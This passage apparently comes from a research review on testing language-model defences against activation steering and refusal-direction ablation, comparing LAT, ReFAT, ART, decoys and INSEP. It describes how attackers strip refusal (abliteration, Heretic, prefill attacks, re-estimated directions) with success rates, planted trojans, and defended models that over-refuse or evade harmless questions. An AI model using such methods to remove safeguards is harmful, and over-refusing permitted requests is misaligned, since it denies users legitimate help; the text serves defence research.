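Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared several of these controls on language models without defensive training. They were testing a theory about superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. An active concept therefore produces a little interference along the directions of others. To compute with these concepts, a network has to suppress the interference while still responding to real signals. They call this feature-specific error correction. If the theory is right, the network should be more sensitive to perturbations along concept directions than along other directions, including mixtures of concepts.

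Earlier work had found that small perturbations to ordinary activations have almost no effect on later layers. This region of low response is called an activation plateau. To find its edge, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned the activation a towards a direction d by an angle θ while keeping its length constant:

a(θ) = a cos θ + ‖a‖ (d⊥/‖d⊥‖) sin θ

Here d⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. In their main experiment, they did this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau "breaks" at the smallest angle where this movement exceeds a threshold.

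They set a separate threshold for each pair of directions, at half the maximum response to the less effective of the two. They had first tried a single threshold based on the response to random directions, but sensitivity varied too much between directions (by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure). The least effective directions never reached that threshold, while the most effective passed it at very small angles. A robustness test with a single cut-off could have the same problem.

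#### What the exponent p measures

The next step was to turn the activation towards mixtures of two perpendicular directions. A mixing angle φ of 0° means the first direction alone, and 90° means the second. If the plateau breaks at θ₁ for the first, θ₂ for the second and θ for a mixture, the fitted equation is

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)^p + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)^p = 1

When p = 2, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same distance as the pure directions, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. When p is above 2, the mixture breaks it at a greater distance. For two equally effective directions mixed in equal parts, sin θ must be larger by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p). This factor is 1 at p = 2, about 1.05 at p = 2.3, and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

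The concept vectors were contrastive directions, which are differences in means over matched prompts. Of the 33 vectors, 14 were for concepts such as gender and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. Two other sets of candidate features came from MELBO, which searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, and from a sparse autoencoder.

| Type of direction | Median p | Mean p (95% confidence interval) |
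|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) |
| MELBO | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) |
| Random-pair difference | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) |
| Isotropic random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) |
| Principal component | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) |

The most informative control is the random-pair difference, which has the same covariance as a contrastive direction and almost the same construction, but no shared concept. Its exponent p is close to 2, so neither covariance nor averaging explains the higher value for contrastive directions. Gradually rotating contrastive directions towards random ones lowered p steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The mean p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and across changes in layer, source of text and measure of response.

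The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture needs only about 5% more push than a pure direction. Imperfect concept vectors might hide a stronger effect. In an artificial network whose true features were known, p was between 3 and 3.4 for those features, but between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the plateaus could instead come from a general robustness the models learned, or from a mechanism that returns activations to their normal region without any correction specific to features. In preliminary searches for directions with a high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

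#### What plateaus mean for a robustness test

Random directions can still break the plateau when p is about 2. The equation divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle, so p compares a mixture with its parts and leaves out how strong those parts are. In the artificial network, single features broke the plateau at perturbation lengths of 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture of two at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93. Random directions needed to be only about 40% longer than single features, although their overlap with any one feature was tiny. The 64-fold difference calculated earlier applies to a single quantity, such as the model's preference for the word London, whereas the plateau measure counts change anywhere in the output, and a random vector contains a little of every feature.

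A tester needs to know how random vectors affect the original model. If a defended model withstands a small random vector, the reason may be a plateau that existed before training. A wider plateau after training is better evidence that training changed something, though removing sensitive directions could also widen it.

### An orthogonal direction must also have an effect

An attack has to use directions outside the trained subspace to test whether protection extends beyond it. An arbitrary orthogonal direction is not enough, because even an undefended model may tolerate large perturbations along most such directions.

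*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. Tang, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals. From the 4,096-dimensional activations at layer 30, they estimated a 73-dimensional subspace that was closely associated with the answers.

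They then added random noise to the model's activations on questions it had answered correctly. The noise was confined to the subspace, confined to its complement (everything perpendicular to the subspace), or unrestricted, with the same norm relative to the activation in each case. At about twice the activation's norm, noise inside the subspace reduced accuracy to just over 20%, while the other two kinds left it at roughly two-thirds. At the highest norm, all three destroyed performance.

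Confining noise to fewer dimensions does not in general make it more damaging. If an experimenter picks a new random 73-dimensional subspace each time, draws noise inside it and scales it to a fixed norm, the result is equally likely to point in any direction. It has the same distribution as unrestricted noise of that norm, so on average it does the same damage. The greater harm from the chosen subspace must therefore come from which directions it contains.

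Patching works differently because the size of the change depends on how much of the difference between two activations lies in the subspace. Tang and colleagues tried to switch the model from one relation to another by patching in activations from a prompt about the second. This succeeded in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, and 3.3% with a subspace learned from unrelated tasks. Without a patch, the answer matched the second relation in 2.5% of cases. The random subspace would contain only about 2% of the squared length of the difference on average, so it may have failed partly because it changed the activations so little.

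They also patched the complement of the learned subspace, which makes up 98% of the dimensions. They used activations from prompts with correct examples to try to restore accuracy on prompts with corrupted ones. Patching the complement left accuracy at 40.0%, while patching the learned subspace raised it to 60.5%. Accuracy with correct examples in the prompt was 66.0%. The number of dimensions changed therefore doesn't explain the result.

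Suppose a defender trained this model to ignore the 73-dimensional subspace. A tester who added noise only in the complement might find that the trained model did well, but the original did too, so the result wouldn't show that training had helped. The test therefore needs an effective orthogonal direction, one that is perpendicular to the trained subspace but still changes the original model's behaviour. One candidate is the part of a held-out concept vector that lies outside the trained subspace. The tester should rescale it to a norm within the perturbation budget and check that it changes the original model's behaviour while the answer stays coherent.

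If the vectors that pass this check still work on the trained model, its resistance doesn't extend beyond the trained subspace, at least in those directions, which is what subspace removal predicts. If they fail, the resistance is broader than the training vectors suggest. It still may not be genuine robustness, because training could have removed more than the span of the training vectors or changed which direction represents the concept.

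The third step also guards against a problem with the projection itself. If 96% of a vector's squared length lies inside the trained subspace, only a fifth of its length remains after the first step. Restoring the original length then multiplies any estimation error in the remainder by five, and the result may no longer represent the concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim avoided a similar distortion by using only pairs of contrastive directions with an absolute cosine below 0.1, so that making one perpendicular to the other kept its cosine with its original direction above 0.99.

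The tester can also search for an effective direction from the start. MELBO adjusts a direction until it changes later activations as much as possible, without needing labelled prompts. Restricting this kind of search to directions perpendicular to U would produce a much stronger test than random draws. But a large change in later activations doesn't guarantee a particular change in behaviour, so the tester should still try each direction on the original model.

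*Steerable by Design* shows how a robustness result can mislead without a check on the original effect. It measured how much of a steered concept survived prompts written to suppress it. On one comparison model, several steering methods appeared robust against a trained attacker, mostly because they had barely steered the model before the attack.

### When random directions do have an effect

Steering along random directions can also weaken a language model's refusal of harmful requests. In one study, removing a random direction changed a model's answers about its own behaviour, which makes it harder to tell what a chosen direction does.

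Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied prefill attacks, in which someone else writes the start of a model's answer to get it to continue with harmful content. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had intended the answer. They defined the recognition gap as the share of ordinary answers the model said it had intended, minus the same share for prefilled answers. Where the attack had changed whether the answer was harmful, Qwen3-14B said it had intended 86.8% of ordinary answers and 12.7% of prefilled ones, a gap of 74.1 percentage points.

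They then ablated the refusal direction, which separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, in six models. The gap fell to within 6 points of zero in every model. This suggests that the models' ability to disown a prefilled answer depends on the mechanism behind refusal. But other ablations might have had the same effect, so testing this conclusion requires a control.

The control was to ablate ten random directions, one at a time. On the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this also narrowed the gap on average. Ablating the refusal direction narrowed it more than ablating any of the random ones on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but on Qwen3-14B, the model with the largest original gap, ablating a random direction narrowed it about as much. The difference was clearest on Gemma-3-27B, where the gap averaged 17.6 points after random ablation, close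 to its original size, and fell to 2.4 points after ablating the refusal direction.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction can account for the recognition gap but isn't the only direction that affects it. The evidence for a specific role varies by model. On Qwen3-14B, the refusal direction appears to have a striking effect when compared with the unaltered model, but the random control shows that much of this effect may not be specific to it. The Gemma-3-12B results warrant caution because the search didn't find a clean refusal direction, and ablation also removed a good deal of harmless behaviour.

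It is unclear why random ablation has such a large effect. Removing one random direction from a 4,096-dimensional activation typically changes it by only 1.6% of its length. Scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 2.1 points of the original, so general damage to the models probably doesn't explain the effect. The answers about intent may be unusually sensitive to small changes, or some other part of the editing process may affect them. A sham edit, which puts the model through the same process without removing anything, would help to tell these apart. If the sham edit also narrowed the gap, the random directions would not be responsible.

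### How many random draws are needed?

The number of random directions limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Suppose a tester compares the chosen direction with n random ones, and b of them have an effect at least as large. The one-sided rank p-value (unrelated to the exponent p above) is

(b + 1)/(n + 1)

If the chosen direction were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With ten random draws, it would come first by luck one time in eleven, so even a direction that beats all ten can't have a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random directions, and reaching 0.01 takes 99. Testing 50 concepts with a simple correction for multiple comparisons lowers the required p-value to 0.001 for each, which takes 999 draws. More prompts would make the estimate for each direction more precise, but they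 wouldn't lower the 1/11 limit.

Agreement between models can add evidence. In the prefill study, the refusal direction beat all ten random directions on three of the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. If it were no different from a random direction, and the four results were independent, it would come first on at least three models only about 0.3% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because models trained in similar ways may not give independent results.

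The rank also ignores the size of the difference. In the MNIST experiment, the rank p-value couldn't go below 1/6 with five random subspaces, even though the chosen subspace's result differed from the random subspaces' results by more than a hundred times the range of those results. Comparing a result with the average and spread of the random draws takes the size into account, but requires an assumption about how the effects are distributed. Ten draws give little information about rare random directions with large effects.

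Only independent draws count towards the sample size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim formed 710 pairs from 40 random-pair differences, but pairs that share a direction are not independent. Treating each pair as a separate observation could have made the confidence intervals much too narrow, so they calculated the intervals by resampling the directions.

In a robustness test, random directions are used to estimate how often a random direction breaks the defence. If none of n independent draws breaks it, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For ten draws that is 26%, so one random direction in four could still break the defence. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 draws without a success. Even then, the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for a direction that works.

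## Does resistance survive when the direction is estimated again on the trained model?

An attacker who can read a trained model's activations can estimate the concept vector again on that model, rather than drawing directions at random or reusing a vector from an earlier version. If the old vector fails but the new one works, training has moved the representation without protecting it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of refusal, in which experimenters ablate the refusal direction and measure how often a model still declines harmful requests. A robust model would keep refusing them and still answer harmless ones.

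### How a moved direction defeats an old vector

Suppose that a model refuses when an activation has a large component along the unit vector r, and that after training it uses another unit vector, r′, instead. Let c be the cosine between the two, and let a harmful request add sr′ to the activation. Ablating the old direction leaves s(r′ − cr). The model reads only the component of this along r′, which is

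s(1 − c²)

With c = 0.3, ablating r leaves 91% of the signal and the model still refuses, although ablating r′ would remove the signal completely. Steering is less sensitive to the mismatch because adding αr still adds αc along r′, so the old vector keeps 30% of its strength. The same change in direction can therefore make a model look almost immune to ablation but only partly resistant to steering.

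Testing both vectors on the trained model narrows down the explanations:

| Old vector | Re-estimated vector | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Training gave little protection |
| Fails | Works | The representation moved |
| Works | Fails | The new estimate misses a direction the model still uses |
| Fails | Fails | Robustness, removal, or a usable direction that neither estimate found |

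If an attack succeeds with the old vector but not with the newly estimated one, the defence has stopped the estimator from finding the direction, much as obfuscated gradients stop a gradient attack from finding one. If both vectors fail, the tester should also check that the estimation method works on the undefended model, as with held-out vectors.

### Latent adversarial training

Some defences already recompute the attack as the model changes. At each step, latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for the most damaging perturbation to the current network's activations, then adjusts the weights to lower the worst-case loss given in the first section, summed over the training examples.

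Casper and colleagues compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the input (or, for text, the embeddings), and with random activation perturbations of the same norm. In their image experiment, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on 18 classes of attack not used in training. They left out two of the original 20 classes because they resembled the pixel perturbations used in ordinary adversarial training.

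Each method was scored on its trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. LAT produced all the best trade-offs, and its improvement on this measure was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training. Most of the networks trained on pixel perturbations became less accurate under the 18 new attacks than before. On a text classifier, LAT's advantage was only about 1%.

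The experimenters also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a network give a chosen wrong answer, and measured whether later training removed them. On Llama-2-7b-chat, LAT removed trojans better than embedding perturbations with one dataset and worse with another. Every method, including LAT, entrenched the trojans under some settings.

These tests show that training on perturbed activations can protect against unfamiliar inputs, but not that the network resists new activation perturbations, which Casper and colleagues say was not their goal. They ran no jailbreak tests, and they found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer.

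### Refusal vectors from three versions of Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested how LAT affects the refusal direction. They compared the standard Llama-2-7b-chat with two further-trained versions, one using LAT and one using adversarial perturbations of the embeddings. They estimated a refusal vector on each model, then measured resistance as the share of 520 harmful requests each model still refused after ablation.

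| Model | Its own vector | Standard model's vector | LAT model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | (its own) | 10.8% |
| Embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | (its own) |

The LAT model's refusal rate is 25.8% with the old vector, the highest in that column. With a vector from the LAT model's own activations, the rate falls to 16.9%, the lowest of the three models under their own vectors. A tester who used only the old vector would have missed this drop. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT made the model more resistant to vectors from other models and more vulnerable to its own.

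The evidence that the choice of vector matters is stronger than the evidence that the LAT model is more vulnerable than the standard model. Within the LAT model, the 95% confidence intervals for the old and new vectors don't overlap. But when each model is tested with its own vector, the two models differ by only 3.5 percentage points, and their intervals overlap.

Comparing models under their own vectors also mixes how well the model resists with how good the vector is. The LAT vector did the most damage to every model in the table, but under it the LAT model refused more often than the other two. LAT therefore seems to have produced a better attack vector without making the model easier to attack with any given vector. For the model with embedding training, its own vector was the weakest of the three, so its 38.1% refusal rate reflects a poor estimate more than resistance. Because a re-estimated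 vector is not always the strongest available, a fair comparison uses each model's lowest refusal rate across the vectors. By that measure the LAT model comes first, with 16.9% against 13.7% and 10.8%, though its lead over embedding training is within the margin of error.

Abbas and colleagues attribute the LAT vector's strength to refusal being concentrated in fewer directions, which may let an estimate from a limited set of prompts capture it better. They applied a singular value decomposition to the differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model (54% and 20%), 54% in the standard model (49% and 5%), and 49% after embedding training (44% and 5%). However, three-quarters of the LAT model's increase over the standard model lies in the second direction, and ablating a single vector can remove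 only one direction. They didn't test whether ablating both would lower refusal further, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

### Training refusal to persist after ablation

A defender can include the ablation in training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) first tested whether jailbreak prompts work through the refusal direction. They measured the average shift that each of four kinds of successful jailbreak caused in three models' activations. The shifts tended to point away from refusal, and the match was much closer than with a control direction computed from two random halves of the prompts. When the researchers held the refusal component at its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working.

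ReFAT, a defence by Yu and colleagues, replaces the component of a harmful request's activation along the refusal direction with its average value on harmless prompts, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It recomputes the direction every four training steps, so the estimate can track the refusal direction if it changes during training. Yu and colleagues argue that this ablation approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could choose, which would let the defender skip the compute-intensive search that LAT performs at each step.

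Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, propose a similar method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). Abliteration is the common name for removing a refusal direction, usually by editing the weights permanently. At every step, ART estimates the direction at each layer of the current model, simulates the removal that would do the most damage, and trains the model to give harmful answers less often after it. The researchers tested ART alone and on top of SEAM and TAR, two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. These are the results for Gemma 3 1B:

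| Existing safeguard | Attack success without ART | With ART | Harmless requests refused without ART | With ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0% | 11% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3% | 9% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5% |

The attack estimated its directions on the defended models, so the fall in its success rate from 93% to 49% can't come from an outdated vector. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART lowered the success rate from 99% to 65%. Fine-tuning attacks succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART. ART seems to make refusal depend less on any single direction, but an attacker who estimates the direction again still succeeds on half to two-thirds of requests.

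These percentages also come from a stricter test than most. Kuo and colleagues ran the attack with many settings and counted a request as broken if any of them produced a harmful answer. On a Llama 3.1 8B model with SEAM, a single setting chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, a single setting chosen in advance using other prompts succeeded on 58%, and the full set of 96 settings succeeded on 73%. There are therefore many ways to test a defence by estimating the direction again, and a defence that passes one test may fail most of the others.

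### Misleading the estimate with decoys

Another way to defend refusal is to leave it where it is and spoil the attacker's estimate. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, alter a small number of little-used neurons and keep the rest of the weights fixed. Each altered neuron responds to a, the activation's component along the refusal direction, and writes a vector perpendicular to that direction. The length of this decoy is proportional to

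a² × σ(βa)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and β sets how steeply it does so. With β = 1, the expression is about 8.6 at a = 3 but only 0.7 at a = 1 and 0.4 at a = −3. Harmful requests therefore produce large decoys and harmless ones produce small ones, and the difference in means points mostly along the decoy.

For example, suppose harmful and harmless activations differ on average by 3 along the refusal direction and by 12 along the decoy. The estimated direction is then (3, 12) divided by its length, and its cosine with the true refusal direction is only 0.24. Muhamed and colleagues prove a bound of this kind on how much the attacker's directions can overlap with the subspace that causes refusal.

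A small overlap doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Ablating the estimated direction from (3, 12) leaves (0, 0), because projecting out the difference in means always makes the two averages equal. Refusal can then survive only if it relies on something the averages miss, or if the decoy changes size between the estimate and the ablation. For example, if an ablation at an earlier layer kept the decoy from appearing, the activation would be (3, 0), and ablating the same direction would leave 94% of the refusal component. The geometry doesn't determine which of these happens, so it matters that the method also simulates the attack while optimising the decoys and penalises any change the attack makes to the model's output.

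On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the decoys cut the standard attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%, and the rate was below 10% on all six model families tested. The researchers then re-estimated the direction several times on the defended model, each time keeping the earlier ablations in place. In the worst case, the success rate rose to 65%, compared with 58% for the best of the trained defences under the same test. Heretic, an automated tool that searches over many ablations, succeeded 18% of the time with the decoys and 88.7% without them.

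The rise from 1.8% to 65% suggests that the low figure mostly reflected a bad estimate of the direction. The defence still has practical value, since one optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor and many attackers would use only the standard method. But the original refusal direction is still in the model, so the old vector might work when a new one fails. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy of the original model, so their claim doesn't cover that test. If the original is already public, a robustness claim has to cover attacks that use it.

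### Reducing the separability that the estimate relies on

An estimator has nothing to find if harmful and harmless activations no longer differ along the direction it computes. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model towards that condition. For each prompt x, let p(x) be the component of its activation along the current difference in means. They define separability at a layer as

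(mean of p over harmful prompts − mean of p over harmless prompts)² / (variance of p over harmful prompts + variance of p over harmless prompts)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, the ratio of the squared gap between the means to the sum of the variances is 16/2 = 8. Moving the means to 3.2 and 2.8 and doubling the variances lowers it to 0.16/4 = 0.04. Shrinking all the activations would not change the ratio, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. On Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP's training reduced the gap between the means from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the standard deviation from 0.39 to 1.33.

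INSEP recomputes the direction from every new batch of prompts and trains on the half of each batch in which the two classes are easiest to tell apart. Selecting this half matters less than the ratio itself. When the half was chosen at random, with the same weight on separability, the overall score described below fell only from 0.878 to 0.856 on Qwen2.5-7B.

On its own, the ratio would reward a model for losing the distinction between harmful and harmless requests altogether, as linear concept erasure would. The training loss therefore has four parts:

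λ_d × (separability ÷ its starting value) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

R is low when the model reproduces its original refusals of harmful requests, and C is low when it reproduces its original answers to harmless ones. P is low when the model refuses harmful requests even when the start of its answer is prefilled. The λ weights set how much each part counts. Together, the last three parts push the model to keep refusing in ways that don't show up in the difference in means.

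In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B without the separability term, harm after difference-in-means ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the term for harmless answers, average harm over all attacks fell from 0.056 to 0.031, but the share of coherent answers also fell, from 100% to 59%.

### Why low harm can mean a broken model

A harm classifier has the same blind spot as the scorer in the bread example, because it counts gibberish as safe. It also counts an answer to a different question, or a claim not to have understood, as safe. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measure coherence (the share of answers that are well-formed text), directness (the share that address the question), over-refusal of harmless requests, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They combine these into one score:

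(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU accuracy ÷ original MMLU accuracy)

The minimum stops a model from making up for incoherent answers by rarely refusing. AMRA, a decoy defence, replaces refusal activations with random stand-ins and adjusts the layers that read them. On Qwen2.5-7B, its mean harm was 0.063, slightly better than INSEP's 0.075. However, only 53% of its answers were direct, and it kept 85% of the original MMLU accuracy, so its score is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 = 0.42, compared with 0.925 × 0.936 × 1 = 0.87 for INSEP.

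Similar failures recur across the evaluation. LAT reduced harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests. ART made the same model evasive. On a sample of 500 harmful prompts, it gave 163 non-answers that a keyword matcher counted as compliance and a language-model judge counted as refusals. The model never gave a harmful answer when the researchers followed up on these 163 conversations, but it also evaded harmless questions, answering only 67% of them directly.

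These quality measures describe how the defended model normally behaves, but harm comes from the model after an attack. If an attack turned the model's answers into gibberish, harm would fall and the quality measures would not detect the damage. Brugere and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising attack settings that change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, but reporting coherence after each attack would address it directly.

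### Seven defences, five attacks and eight models

The evaluation covered eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The defences included INSEP, ReFAT, ART, AMRA and LAT, as well as representation rerouting, which trains a model to divert its activations on harmful content, and Booster, which defends against harmful fine-tuning. Three of the five attacks start from a difference in means: plain ablation, a version that also corrects for the average harmless activation, and Heretic. The fourth removes several local directions found by a self-organising map, and the fifth is a prefill attack. The researchers trained each defence three times and, for three of the attacks, repeated the estimate three times on each trained model.

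| Defence | Mean harm | Mean score | Score under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest mean score on every model. It also scored highest under the strongest attack on every model except Mistral-7B, where representation rerouting scored slightly higher but produced coherent text only 62% of the time. INSEP's score was 7% lower under the strongest attack than on average, while LAT's was 58% lower. A defence that resists one method of removing a direction can fail against another. Plain ablation and the corrected version used the same cached estimates of the refusal direction,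 but LAT's mean harm was 0.436 under plain ablation and 0.043 under the corrected version.

INSEP also increased over-refusal on all eight models, with the largest rise on Phi-4, from 10% to 22%. On Mistral-7B, mean harm was 0.29, and the protection was much weaker than on the other models.

Surprisingly, mean harm was higher with ReFAT than with no defence. Muhamed and colleagues, by contrast, list ReFAT among the trained defences that preserve refusal under standard ablation. The implementation may explain part of this difference. No public code exists for ReFAT, ART or AMRA, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt all three from the papers. Their version of ReFAT also increased harm from the prefill attack, from 0.34 to 0.50. That attack doesn't estimate a direction, so their version seems to have weakened refusal in general.

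INSEP's developers ran the comparison themselves, but more careful tuning of their own method is unlikely to be the only reason for its advantage on Qwen2.5-7B. They searched over 100 training runs for each of five defences on that model. The best score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 for representation rerouting and from 0.61 to 0.73 for ART, but both remained below INSEP's 0.86 at its default settings.

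### How far does INSEP's claim reach?

INSEP's central claim is that removing the estimated direction no longer removes refusal, whichever prompts the attacker uses for the estimate. The best support comes from measurements on Llama-3.2-1B, including the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means the direction separates harmful from harmless prompts no better than chance.

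| Model | AUC along the difference in means | Harm after removing it | AUC along the best linear separator | Harm after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.997 | 0.540 | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | 0.488 | 0.032 | 0.999 | 0.036 |

After training, the difference in means barely separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Another linear direction still separates them almost perfectly, but removing it doesn't make the model comply either. Brugere and colleagues suggest that this direction reflects the prompts' subject matter rather than the decision to refuse, since it already separates the two classes at the first layer. That can't fully explain the direction's role in the undefended model, where removing it raised harm from 0.08 to 0.395.

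The result also held with new data. When the researchers estimated the difference in means from prompts that INSEP had not trained on, the AUC rose to 0.65, but harm after ablation was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. This check matters because the prompts used for the main attacks overlapped heavily with INSEP's training data. So far it has been run only on the smallest Llama model.

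There is also reason to expect that a usable direction remains. The defended model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its activations must differ between the two. Non-linear classifiers separated the two classes with an AUC of at least 0.949. The difference in means is also still fairly consistent. Estimates from separate sets of prompts had an average cosine of about 0.8 with each other, down from 0.99 before training. An attacker rescales the vector to unit length, so a small but consistent difference still gives a stable direction. INSEP's protection must therefore come from this direction no longer carrying refusal, and an attacker might find another one that does.

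The attack partly recovers when the direction is estimated from activations at a different token. INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. On Llama-3.2-1B, removing a direction estimated at that token gave a harm of 0.039, while removing one estimated at the token before it gave 0.128. When the attack could choose among the last five tokens and all the layers, worst-case harm reached 0.328. This is still far below the undefended model's 0.795, but about eight times the harm at the position INSEP defended. Extending the training to all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many training steps.

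The results for the strongest attacks on INSEP support the same conclusion. The self-organising map, which removes several local directions and doesn't depend on the difference in means, was the strongest attack on four of the eight models. Its mean harm was still low, at 0.113, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the direction INSEP trains against. Heretic, the strongest attack on every undefended model, reached only 0.081, probably because it searches among ablations built on the estimate that INSEP corrupts.

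Brugere and colleagues did not run two harder tests. One is an attack that optimises a direction directly on the defended model. The other is the repeated estimation that raised the success rate against decoys from 1.8% to 65%, which they omitted because the decoy paper appeared after they had run their evaluation. INSEP collapses one direction at a time at each layer, and the researchers say that collapsing several jointly is untested. An estimate made after the first ablation could therefore find a direction that INSEP's training did not collapse.

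## Does the network correct the perturbation, or does it never take effect?

Suppose a defended model still gives a good bread recipe when the London vector is added to its residual stream, and a newly estimated vector also fails to change the answer. An experimenter can then trace the vector's effect from layer to layer. A network has to respond to a perturbation before it can correct it, so at least one layer before the output should behave differently when the vector is present. If training stopped the later layers from reading the direction, they should write nearly the same thing to the residual stream with or without the vector.

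### Subtracting the clean run

The experimenter runs the model twice on the same text, once normally and once with αv added at some layer. At each later layer ℓ, they subtract one activation from the other:

Δ_ℓ = h_ℓ (with the vector) − h_ℓ (without it)

At the injection layer, Δ is αv. Both runs have to process the same tokens, because once the steered model generates different tokens, Δ also includes their effect.

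Δ changes only when a layer writes something different in the two runs. Suppose αv = (4, 0). If the next layer adds (−3, 0) to Δ, Δ becomes (1, 0), and the layer has cancelled three-quarters of the vector. If it adds (0, 3) instead, Δ becomes (4, 3). The cosine with the original vector drops to 0.8, but Δ still contains all of the original vector. A trace should therefore include the component along v as well as the cosine.

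A vector that later layers don't read stays in the stream, so a long Δ doesn't mean that the vector has any effect. The experimenter also needs to measure its effect on the output. One option is the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an intermediate activation to see which words already score highest.

| What happens to the vector | Explanation it favours | What else could cause it |
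|---|---|---|
| It stays, and later layers write the same as before | Later layers don't read the direction | The direction had no effect before training either |
| It disappears immediately | A projection removes it | One layer reads it and cancels it |
| It shrinks over several layers | Gradual correction | Rescaling, or a tolerance the model already had |
| It turns into another direction | The network is processing it | Ordinary drift between layers |
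| It changes the favoured output, and later layers change it back | Late correction | Suppression that depends on the prompt |

Shrinking is the easiest pattern to misread. If the residual stream grows from length 100 to length 400 as layers add to it, an untouched vector of length 50 falls from half the stream's length to an eighth. Normalisation then reduces the vector's effect, although no layer has counteracted it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured a related effect after ablating attention heads. The resulting change in the final normalisation's scale alone compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect on the output, averaged across many layers.

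### Undefended models produce similar traces

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, traced steering vectors through models that nobody had trained to resist steering. They used reinforcement learning to find vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and then computed the shift Δ at every later layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the shifts for individual tokens had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the mean shift one layer after the injection. This average fell in later layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again near the end of the network.

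The shifts also became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for the later layers. Sinii and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove a different mechanism, since two perpendicular vectors can cause the same behaviour. To check, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals, and neither worked as well. By the final layer, the average shifts from every injection layer except the last had pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, and both this convergence and the earlier drift can happen without a defence.

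A model can also recover from a perturbation without any added defense. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved a model's activations to unusual positions and tested whether they returned to their normal path. They recovered fairly well after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, but not after changes at layer 0 or at layer 31, the second-to-last. The activation plateaus that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied are another kind of built-in tolerance. A trace of a defended model should therefore be compared with a trace of the original model, using the same vector, strength and text.

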